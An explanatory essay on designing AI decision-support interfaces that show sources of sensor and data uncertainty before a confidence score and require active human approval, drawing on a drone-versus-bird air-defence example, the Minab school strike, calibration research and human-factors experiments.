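# Showing the sources of uncertainty before a confidence score, and requiring active approval of AI outputs

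## What is the design, and what is it meant to prevent?

Many AI systems label something, such as a spot on a medical scan, a dot on a radar screen or a building on a map, and a person decides what to do about it. Often the system also gives a confidence score, which is a numerical estimate of how likely the label is to be right.

The interface first lists what may be wrong with the data behind the AI's label, such as a dirty camera, a jammed radar or a record that nobody has updated for years. It then shows the confidence score, and nothing happens until the person explicitly authorises the output.

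The design is meant to prevent two problems. A person may trust a high confidence score based on bad data, and a person whose job is to approve an AI's outputs may end up approving them without looking. Such procedural approval meets the requirement for a human signature without any review of the outputs.

### One decision, screen by screen

In a hypothetical example, an operator watches the airspace over a military base, where a radar and a camera follow whatever flies nearby. The system keeps a track (a running record of positions) for each object and labels the object "drone" or "bird". If the operator authorises the label "drone", a crew may shoot the object down or jam its radio link.

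If the operator mistakes a bird for a drone, the crew fires needlessly over an inhabited area, and if the operator mistakes a drone for a bird, people may die. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a port in Kuwait, and an Army review found that radar had not detected it, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Requiring operators to approve labels can't prevent that kind of failure, because an undetected object never gets a label.

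Now suppose a new track appears and the operator opens it. The first screen carries no label and no score, only three lines:

- Camera: lens fogged.
- Radar: jamming in this direction.
- Last measured position: 40 seconds old.

Each line names a source of uncertainty, a concrete reason the output may be wrong. The fogged lens is a case of sensor degradation, a loss of performance from dirt, weather, wear or damage. The jamming is interference, in which outside signals corrupt what the radar receives. The old position is a data gap. The dot on the map may still be moving, but the system is projecting its path from an earlier course and speed, and a small drone can cover half a kilometre in that time.

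Unlike a bare number, a notice of this kind can also point to a remedy. An operator who knows that the lens is fogged won't waste time zooming in to look for wings, and might call a lookout with binoculars instead.

The second screen adds the output, "Drone, 0.9". Whether to trust that number depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the system is well calibrated, about 90% of the outputs it scores at 0.9 are right. Calibration describes a batch of outputs, so it doesn't guarantee that this one is right. If engineers collected that batch with clean sensors, it may also be a poor guide to accuracy on a foggy morning with a jammed radar.

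On the third screen, the operator can authorise the label, reject it, or hold the track and collect more data. The approval step is the act of authorising an output. Here it's a click, but a designer could require more, such as a typed reason or a second person's signature.

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means that operators accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An operator can fail at this by authorising every track, which accepts the false labels along with the correct ones, or by rejecting every track, which catches all the errors but lets every drone through.

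Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than is appropriate. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes people who trust such a system's output too readily and also ignore signs of trouble that it has not flagged. In the example, the operator might authorise "drone" because of the 0.9 alone, or might ignore a buzzing object outside the window because the screen labels it a bird. The second error is also a risk of the design itself, because operators who get used to source notices may take an empty first screen as proof that the data are fine.

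### Who has to act before the machine does

The approval step specifies exactly what happens if the human does nothing. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, published a ten-level scale of how a person and a computer divide a job. The airspace system could fall almost anywhere on this scale.

| Level | Who does what | The airspace system at that level |
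| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The human does everything up to the final execution | The operator studies the raw radar and camera pictures and labels each track alone |
| 2–4 | The computer lists options (2), suggests one (3) or selects one (4), and the human acts on it or doesn't | The system proposes "drone", and the operator alerts the crew or leaves it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The system alerts the crew once the operator presses "Authorise" |
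| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it | The system alerts the crew after a countdown unless the operator presses "Stop" |
| 7–9 | The computer does the whole job and reports afterwards: always (7), on request (8), or if it determines that the human should know (9) | The operator reads about the engagement in a log |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to act and whether to report | The operator may never learn that there was a track |

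At level 5, called management by consent, the machine may not act until the operator explicitly agrees. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless the operator stops it. If the operator is distracted or busy with another track, a level 5 system lets the object fly on, while a level 6 system sends the crew after it.

Consent may not be the better choice everywhere, because there may be no time to ask for it when a fast missile is approaching. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, though only within narrow limits that a human sets beforehand. The case for consent is strongest where an error would be grave and irreversible and there is time to pause.

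The scale describes formal authority but doesn't account for how closely the operator pays attention. An operator who presses "Authorise" on every track within a second has a level 5 interface but gets roughly the same results as at level 7, where the machine acts first and the human learns of it afterwards.

### Three claims in one design

It's easy to discuss the interface as a single idea that either works or doesn't. It actually rests on three separate claims:

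1. Naming the sources of uncertainty improves the operator's judgement, compared with a score alone.
2. Showing those sources before the score improves it further.
3. Having to approve each output actively keeps the operator judging.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. No experiment appears to have tested all of them together, so a result on one shouldn't count as support for the rest.

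One reason to name the sources of uncertainty is that very different problems can produce the same confidence score. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, made a related point to Keating. Bad intelligence officers have always failed to report the uncertainty behind their data, she said, and AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data come from. She was commenting on a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship's cargo, which CNN's sources said the US military had nearly acted on.

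Even an accurate notice can mislead operators if they don't know whether the score already accounts for the problem it describes. Suppose the system has already lowered its score to 0.9 because the lens is fogged. An operator who reads "lens fogged" and lowers the score further in their head has counted the fog twice, and may reject a correct label.

The case for showing the sources of uncertainty first assumes that first impressions last. Someone who sees "Drone, 0.9" straight away may treat the decision as made and give the notices little weight, while someone who has just read about the fog and the jamming would view the number with some doubt. That is plausible, but the number could instead have more influence when it comes last, because it is then freshest in the reader's mind. Operators who know the layout may also learn to skip to the number.

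Requiring active approval is meant to make people think about whether to accept an AI output. The obvious threat is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly and may soon approve outputs without thinking.

### The school in Minab

Demand for interfaces like this comes from cases where people handled bad data and nobody stopped it. In the worst recent case, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll.

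The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Within two weeks, The Washington Post reported that the building was on a US target list and that an intelligence error was the probable cause. The story ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Satellite images showed that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015. According to Air Force Times, Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

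On paper, this was management by consent at several stages. A former senior defence official told the Post that, under the procedure, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said after the strike that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Officials intended to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the findings therefore comes from anonymous officials and deserves some caution.

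The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database. Staff reportedly reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, and nobody corrected the entry. The New York Times, as cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with a commercial image from 2018, which already shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

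The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that staff used the Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir, to cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Central Command had reduced its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no one from that team looked at the site.

In March, nobody outside the investigation could say how much the AI had contributed to the strike. The former defence official warned the Post not to assume that Maven was involved, because he would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* observed that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. According to the September account in the Los Angeles Times, the site went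 into Maven with its old military classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. That makes Maven part of the targeting process, but it doesn't settle whether an AI model or a member of staff picked out the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly adds that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack it.

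Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, some staff showed the second part of automation bias by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, much like the first screen in the airspace example.

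But *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's report that the Pentagon's target-development platform already had alerts about the need to re-verify old information, and that commanders set them aside. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to KEYT, a television station that carried the network's follow-up. Both accounts can be true if the alerts were in one system and the disappointed staff were working in another, but no public document resolves this.

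Minab is weaker evidence for source notices than it first appears. If CNN's sources are right, the chain had a notice and an approval step, and the school was hit anyway. A notice can also show only what the system holds. Because the analyst's 2019 remark was locked in a separate tool, an interface could have shown at most that the record was years out of date, which one of CNN's sources said was obvious. The design would have added a notice that the approving officer could not avoid at the moment of approval, but we can't know whether the officer would have stopped.

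Time pressure also matters. The essay in War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This figure only illustrates the pressure, because it treats the decisions as a single queue, when many people work in parallel and much of the vetting happens beforehand. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, cites a University of Pennsylvania study of ordinary AI users in which a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people followed a faulty AI instead of overriding it. He therefore wants designers to add friction, and argues that a human signature is not the same as human control.

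A common remedy after such cases is to require a human check. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) asks for rules that mandate human verification of lethal actions. The approval chain for Minab already included humans. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An approval button can't demonstrate control by itself. In the airspace example, one operator might read all three notices, call the lookout and press "Authorise", while another presses it without reading anything. If the log records only the click, the two entries are identical.

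## What does a confidence score leave out when sensors fail or data are missing?

The 0.9 beside the label "drone" comes from a short calculation. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, turns the camera image and the radar return into one raw number per category. The softmax formula then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs add up to 1. If the raw number is 2.2 for "drone" and 0 for "bird", the outputs are 9.03/10.03 and 1/10.03, or 0.90 and 0.10. The larger output becomes the confidence score.

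The formula alone doesn't make the score well calibrated, so engineers have to adjust it afterwards using past cases where they know the answer. One common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by the same constant before the softmax step. Suppose that in a set of old recordings, labels with a score near 0.90 were right only 75% of the time. With a constant of 2, the raw number for "drone" drops from 2.2 to 1.1 and the score drops from 0.90 to 0.75. The label stays the same because dividing both raw numbers by 2 doesn't change which is larger.

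The constant reflects how overconfident the classifier was on those recordings, and it stays at 2 when the weather changes. Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared many ways of estimating uncertainty on data that differed from the training data, and found that this kind of calibration, applied after training, was inadequate.

The field has made progress since then. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as mammograms from a different scanner or tissue slides with a different stain. Confidence scores held up better when engineers started from a large pretrained model or averaged several models. Adding a few unrelated pictures to the calibration set helped single models. But better calibration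 on the changed data often meant worse calibration on familiar data. A new scanner is also a milder problem than a jammed radar, so scores would probably hold up less well in the airspace system.

### The same flag in clear air and in fog

Suppose that one track in five near the base is a drone and the rest are birds. In clear conditions, the system flags 95% of the drones and 2% of the birds as drones. With the camera fogged and the radar jammed, it flags 80% of the drones and 15% of the birds. These figures are invented to illustrate real weaknesses. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) notes that fog hampers optical drone detection and that birds cause false alarms on radar. An infrared camera works better in fog, but drones and birds can have overlapping heat profiles, according to *EGD-YOLO* (2025), a paper on telling them apart in distorted video.

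For 1,000 tracks, the example works out as follows:

| | Clear conditions | Camera fogged, radar jammed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drones flagged, out of 200 | 190 | 160 |
| Birds flagged, out of 800 | 16 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are right | 190/206 = 92% | 160/280 = 57% |
| Drones among the tracks labelled "bird" | 10 of 794 (1.3%) | 40 of 720 (5.6%) |

To keep the example simple, every flag gets the same score, which engineers set to 0.92 when they calibrated the system in clear weather. On the foggy morning, the screen still shows 0.92, although birds now cause 43 of every 100 flags.

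The faults make flags less reliable mainly by adding false alarms. If the faults had only made the system miss more drones, a flag would still be right 91% of the time (160 out of 176). If they had only made it flag more birds, a flag would be right 61% of the time (190 out of 310). The missed drones are a separate problem, because an interface that requires approval only for "drone" labels would never present the 40 drones labelled "bird" for approval.

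The score can also be wrong when the sensors are working properly. Suppose a flock migrates past the base, so that only one track in fifty is a drone. Out of 1,000 tracks, the system then flags 19 of the 20 drones and about 20 of the 980 birds, so only 49% of its flags are correct. A list of sensor faults would be empty because no sensor has failed. To catch this problem, the system would have to track how common drones and birds are, separately from monitoring the equipment.

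A real classifier computes a new score for each image, so fog might lower some of the scores, but there is reason to expect that they won't fall by the right amount.

### Noise, limited knowledge and faulty input

A confidence score can miss the effect of poor input because many training methods discard information that doesn't help the classifier find the right answer, as Kläs (2018) explains in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty*. For example, knowing that a picture has low resolution doesn't help a classifier recognise the object in it, but it would help to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. Kläs mentions a separate model for the uncertainty as one possible fix.

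Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data. At a great distance, a drone and a gull may both fill four pixels, and more training pictures will not help a model tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, for instance when the training data did not include a new type of drone. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes the two on the basis that more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

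The uncertainty caused by a fogged lens doesn't fit neatly into either the aleatoric or the epistemic category. Someone can remove it by wiping the lens, but not by adding training data. If the training pictures included fog, the model may treat it as ordinary noise. Otherwise, fog is an unfamiliar input that the model may or may not react to. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the two-way split too simplistic for machine learning, because researchers use the two terms for many more than two concepts.

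Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty can also be wrong. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such estimates, shows that a strongly biased model overestimates the noise in the data. An interface that relied on this estimate might attribute the uncertainty to noisy data when the fault lies in the model, and posting a lookout with binoculars would not correct the model.

Sorting by cause seems more useful for an operator. Kläs separates the errors a model makes even on good data from the additional errors that poor data cause, and adds a category for models used outside the setting they were built for. His example of the third category is a system tested on German traffic signs and then used on American roads. In the airspace system, these causes need different responses. An operator can clean a dirty lens, but if the base has moved to a coast with unfamiliar seabirds, the operator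 may need to stop relying on the labels until engineers have tested the system there.

### Finding the fault

An interface can only list the faults that a system detects. A dead sensor is easy to detect, but Wright (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors*, explains that built-in self-tests check for predefined failure conditions, so they generally miss a sensor that still works but works badly. A camera that loses a few pixels each month may never trigger an alarm. Error-correction software further conceals the decline by compensating for much of the lost performance.

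Wright's alternative is to train software on recordings of healthy and degraded sensors. He and his team tested this at sea, for example by obstructing a lidar (a laser scanner), splashing a weather sensor and disturbing the heading sensor that a radar depends on. He reports that the software detected such cases with high reliability, though the team had staged most of the faults. Identifying a specific cause, he adds, takes further training on the signs of that cause, so a "camera degraded" notice is easier to produce than a "lens fogged" one.

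Some driving systems estimate each sensor's reliability from the same internal features they use to recognise objects. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) reports that its own estimate may barely respond to a shift in colour, and that it levels off when the signal disappears completely. The paper suggests adding a separate sensor-health signal, which is sensible because a dead camera is easy to detect by other means.

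Data gaps can be simpler to detect, because a system can count empty fields and subtract one time from another to show "last measured position: 40 seconds old". But the age of a measurement doesn't show whether anything has changed since. For the school in Minab, a "last reviewed" date could have looked fairly recent despite the old imagery, so the system should show the date of the measurement. And no check on a database will find a fact stored elsewhere, like the analyst's 2019 remark about the school.

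Jamming covers the real signal with noise, so a receiver can often detect it by measuring signal quality. Spoofing, or sending false signals that imitate real ones, is much harder to detect because the false signal can have excellent quality. Wright's examples of spoofing include false echoes on a radar screen and fake satellite-navigation signals that could run a ship aground. He also cites Stuxnet, a computer virus that altered sensor signals so that centrifuges appeared to run normally while they spun themselves apart.

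The best defence against a convincing fake is a second sensor that works differently. If the satellite position drifts while the motion sensors register no movement, one of them must be wrong, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Disagreement is also a useful warning for classifiers. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) found that errors were much more common when the combined confidence fell below the confidence from one input alone, and suggests that conflict between inputs is one explanation. Comparing sensors fails when they share a weakness. Thick fog, for example, can degrade both infrared and ordinary cameras, and both images may then get the same wrong label.

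A confidence score may also fail to show that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Many systems test for such inputs by checking whether the classifier is unsure, or whether its internal features look unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither check shows whether an input is unfamiliar. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so the two produced overlapping features. One standard test scored 0.537 at separating dogs from the familiar pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the same reason, the airspace classifier might confidently label a weather balloon "drone".

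Even a reliable test for unfamiliar inputs would not correct the confidence score. *ReSUL* (2026), a paper on combining sensors, treats detecting such inputs and calibrating confidence as related but distinct aims. A notice reading "unfamiliar object" gives the operator a reason to doubt a score of 0.92, but it doesn't provide a better one.

Combining several of these checks makes sense, and *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes doing so for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. An "input guard" checks the format, range and integrity of the sensor data before an AI system forecasts how a leak will spread. A separate monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs and odd behaviour inside the model, and alerts a human supervisor who can override the output. The researchers tested the forecasts on recorded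 hydrogen releases, but that test doesn't measure how many bad inputs the guard and the monitor would catch, which is what matters for an interface like the one at the air base.

### How doubt gets lost on the way to the screen

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, usually makes a system more accurate. But it also merges their evidence into one score, so the operator can no longer tell which sensor the score depends on.

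A confidence score can rise when a sensor drops out, although one would expect it to fall or stay the same. *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested three fusion methods by removing one input at a time, and confidence rose in a large share of test cases. The methods relied too heavily on different inputs in different cases, so engineers couldn't fix the problem by giving one sensor less weight everywhere. Adding a penalty during training whenever confidence rose after an input was removed improved both calibration and accuracy.

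I'd be careful with their rule in single cases, because a rise can be justified.

If the radar return suggests a drone but the camera shows flapping wings, the camera data should lower the confidence in "drone", and removing that data should raise it. The rule makes more sense as an average over many cases.

A bad sensor can also degrade the results a system gets from a good one. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026), on robots that label their surroundings in 3D, describes this as a recurring failure, with leading systems losing 5 to 16 percentage points on a standard quality measure when a sensor fails or drifts out of alignment. A version that gave unreliable camera features less weight lost only 1.2 points under sensor failures, compared with about 5 for a strong competitor. The reweighting improves the output, but it happens inside the model. Unless the system reports the change, the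 operator won't know that the label now depends almost entirely on one sensor.

Some systems reconstruct the data a missing sensor would have provided, and ReSUL lists several methods for doing this. Reconstruction can improve accuracy, but it creates a risk for whatever component uses the result next.

Suppose that drones and birds are equally common, and that a certain radar return is three times as likely to come from a drone as from a bird. The odds that the object is a drone are then 3 to 1, which is a confidence score of 0.75. If an independent camera image is equally strong evidence of a drone, the odds rise to 9 to 1, a score of 0.9. But if the camera has failed and software has reconstructed its image from the radar return, the image adds no evidence and the correct score is still 0.75. A component that treats the image as a measurement will multiply the odds by three again and report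 0.9.

This is why an inferred value should be labeled as inferred wherever it is used. The dot on the operator's map needs the same label once the system starts projecting its path. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes a robot whose map similarly separates changes known from the robot's plan, changes inferred from evidence, and states trusted for reuse.

Repeated readings can cause the same double counting, because ten frames taken through one fogged lens aren't independent. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) proposes a joint uncertainty estimate for results that combine successive readings from one source.

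Information about uncertainty can be lost even without fusion, when one component passes its result to the next. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, study this in AI agents, where one program chooses a search query or an action and another builds on it. If the second program receives only the result, it cannot distinguish a choice that narrowly beat the alternatives from one that won easily. In their experiments, passing along a signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every language model they evaluated.

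Shi and colleagues also argue that a single confidence number isn't enough, because it can show that a result is risky without showing why or what to do about it. They propose passing on some of the model's internal state, which another program can use but a person can't read. The nearest equivalent for a human operator is a named source of uncertainty.

The airspace system has many of these handovers, from the radar to the tracker to the classifier to the map. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) points out that when drone swarms are used in disaster response, what operators see has already been filtered, fused, scored and ranked. If the tracker has information about the jamming but sends the classifier only a position, no later screen can show the jamming.

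### A radar display that marks its own blind areas

Pilots face one version of this problem with weather radar. Heavy rain absorbs the radar pulse, so little or nothing comes back from whatever lies behind it. On a simple display, that area looks like clear air. Flying's *Reading Radar Right* warns pilots about this false impression, which could lead them to steer around one storm and into another.

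As rain weakens the pulse from Honeywell's Primus 880 radar, the receiver increases its amplification to keep the colours for light and heavy rain accurate. This compensation stops when the receiver reaches its limit, according to the manual, *PRIMUS 880 Digital Weather Radar System*. *Radar Facts*, a chapter from a version of the same manual, explains that the background then changes from black to cyan wherever the radar can no longer give an accurate picture, and anything it detects there turns magenta, the colour for maximum severity. The chapter tells pilots to keep 20 miles away from such areas.

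Black means that the radar detected little or no rain, and cyan means that it couldn't measure properly. A confidence score for "no storm" would hide that difference. Echoes from the ground can also make the function produce invalid markings. The *IntuVue RDR-4000 Weather Radar Pilot's Guide*, for another Honeywell radar with this function, describes a further check in which the pilot switches to the ground-mapping mode and looks behind the storm. If the ground echoes are missing there too, the radar isn't getting through the storm, and there may be more bad weather than the display shows.

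This is easier than the airspace case for two reasons. First, the receiver can detect exactly when it has reached its maximum amplification, whereas a fogged lens has no such clear limit. Second, the radar has a safe default, because treating an unknown area as a severe storm only means a detour. Treating every unclear track as a drone would mean firing at birds over an inhabited area, so the airspace interface has to give the operator enough information to decide.

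### Couldn't the score include all this?

One could object that the 0.92 was a bad score. A good one would have dropped to 0.57 when the lens fogged up and the jamming began, and the operator wouldn't need a separate list of faults.

This is sometimes true, and engineers know how to build such a score. One approach puts an "uncertainty wrapper" around the classifier. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes a wrapper for traffic-sign recognition whose estimates depend on rain, a dirty lens and whether the car is in a region the system was built for. According to *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), a decision tree splits the conditions into groups with similar uncertainty and assigns an estimate to each group. In the airspace example, the wrapper would output 0.92 for the group "clear" and 0.57 for the group "camera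 fogged, radar jammed".

A confidence score has to be calibrated for the conditions the operator is facing. Suppose that engineers calibrate on a mixture of recordings, half from clear days and half from days with fog and jamming. Overall, 350 of 486 flags are right, so the score becomes 0.72. This score is perfectly calibrated by the usual definition, yet it is too low on every clear day and too high on every bad one.

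In *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, Moayedikia (2026) handles missing sensors with a system that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single score. The set must contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. When a sensor drops out, the set may grow from "drone" to "drone or bird". He calibrates the system separately for every combination of available sensors. In tests on one artificial and three real datasets, it met its target for each combination, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

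Accounting for sensor failures in a confidence score takes a lot of data. Three sensors that are either present or absent give seven usable combinations. If each sensor can also be degraded, there are 26, and engineers need labelled examples of every one. Kläs points out that examples with a specific quality problem may be rare and hard to collect. Artificially damaged data can fill some of the gap. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) recalibrated image classifiers on deliberately corrupted pictures, and their scores improved on several kinds of changed data, including natural ones. This approach should help with fog, but it is less reassuring for jamming, because an enemy can switch to a method that nobody has recorded.

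So the objection holds when the system detects the fault, engineers have calibrated it on enough cases with that fault, and the screen shows the adjusted score unchanged. The notice then gives the operator no reason to adjust the probability, and the interface should state that the score already accounts for the fog so that the operator doesn't count it twice.

Even then, the notice can help users choose a remedy, which a score of 0.57 can't. If the cause is fog, a lookout helps, but if it is a drone type that wasn't in the model's training data, a clearer picture may not help the model at all. Moayedikia's own system reports how much uncertainty each sensor contributes, so users can see which missing data would be worth collecting.

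The case for the notice is much stronger when the system detects a fault that nobody has calibrated for, such as a new kind of jamming. The correct score is then unknown, and 0.92 comes from other conditions. The interface could mark the score as untested for these conditions, or withhold it. Experiments with people would be needed to find out whether this improves operators' decisions. If the system doesn't detect the fault, the list of faults will be empty and the score will still be 0.92.

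## Do operators decide better when they are shown how reliable the system is, and why?

People who see a confidence score usually follow the system more when the score is high and less when it is low, but their decisions don't always improve. Fewer experiments have shown people the cause of the uncertainty, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### An icing aid for pilots

The strongest evidence in favour of showing reliability comes from a flight simulator study. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw a confidence level that the system kept updating.

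Pilots who saw the updated level had significantly fewer stalls (losses of lift) caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response didn't work. The reversals may explain part of the reduction in stalls, because ice on the tail can require nearly the opposite response to ice on the wings.

Both groups had some information about reliability, so the experiment compares a fixed figure with one that changes with conditions. This resembles the problem at the air base, where the score stayed at 0.92 after the fog came in. But a pilot can often tell from the aircraft whether a response is working, and undo it if it isn't. An operator who authorises the label "drone" may not get a second chance, so the benefit that comes from reversing a wrong response might not carry over.

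### Better use of the score, but no better decisions

Results from outside the cockpit are weaker. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. After each of 40 guesses, they could keep their own answer or take an AI model's. Half also saw a confidence score showing how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated.

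Showing the model's confidence score helped people judge when to rely on the model. When the score was above 80%, people who saw it used the model's answer more often than people who didn't. At lower scores, seeing it made little difference. Without a score, people relied on the model about equally whether its confidence was high or low. The pattern was the same when people couldn't see the model's answer before choosing whether to hand it the decision.

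But the final answers were no more accurate. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the workers. The workers correctly doubted the model when its score was low, but their own answers to those cases were no better.

The same thing could happen at the air base. Suppose the system flags 100 tracks as drones in fog, and 57 of them really are drones. An operator who authorises all of them makes 57 correct decisions. An operator who distrusts the system and studies the same foggy picture, but is right only 55% of the time, makes 55. Relying instead on a lookout who is right 85% of the time would raise the total to 85. (The figures for the operator and the lookout are invented.) The operator's doubt was reasonable in both cases, but it helped only when better information was available.

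A notice that names the cause can direct the operator to that information, but people may not act on the notice.

Accuracy gains can be misleading too. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. Everything the researchers added to the display made people accept the AI's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy still rose because the AI was much more accurate than they were. Operators who approved everything from such a system would seem to decide well until a sensor failed.

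### A small gain from showing uncertainty

Research on weather forecasts has found that people decide better with a well-calibrated chance of rain than with a plain "rain" or "no rain", according to *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023). Marusich and colleagues tested whether showing the uncertainty of AI predictions also helps. In their first experiment, 445 people judged a person's income, a borrower's credit risk or whether a student would pass. Some had no AI support, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw the prediction with a graphic of its uncertainty.

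The graphic raised accuracy slightly compared with the prediction alone (p = .049). A p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05, so this result is barely significant. The reported test statistics imply a gain of about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly a quarter of the gain from having a prediction. People didn't take significantly longer to decide, and their confidence in their own answers was a better indicator of whether they were right.

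This was a favourable test, because the researchers knew the correct answers and checked the uncertainty figures against them before showing the figures to anyone. An air-defence system facing a new kind of jamming has no such check. Even in this favourable test, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty figures were more accurate than the AI advising them, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its prediction. One likely reason is that participants had exactly the same information as the AI.

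### What a score does to false alarms

A higher confidence score can also make people more willing to report a target that isn't there. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students searched simulated radar images for a hidden enemy target. They saw each image for one second. An aid then gave its confidence that the image contained a target, and the students decided whether one was there.

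The aid's confidence matched the actual share of images with a target. At each confidence level, each student saw 24 good-quality images and 24 poor-quality ones. A false alarm here means reporting a target in an image that has none.

| Aid's confidence | Targets in the 24 good images | Targets students reported in them | False-alarm rate, good images | False-alarm rate, poor images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
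| 25% | 6 | 8.2 | 26% | 41% |
| 50% | 12 | 12.5 | 40% | 58% |
| 75% | 18 | 18.4 | 63% | 81% |

Without the aid, the false-alarm rate was 36% for good images and 57% for poor ones. Spain and Bliss think students used the aid's number as a shortcut instead of weighing the evidence, much as people do in automation bias.

Overall accuracy is a better test of this concern than the rise in false alarms, because even someone who makes the best possible use of a correct 75% should say "target" more readily and so raise more false alarms. The accuracy results support the concern. With good images and an aid that was 75% confident, the averages in the table imply that students found about 14.6 of the 18 targets and raised 3.8 false alarms in the 6 empty images. That makes 16.8 correct answers out of 24, or 70%, whereas saying "target" every time would have scored 75%.

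So the students reported about the right number of targets, but too often in the wrong images. They used the score to adjust how often they said "target", but combined it poorly with what they had seen.

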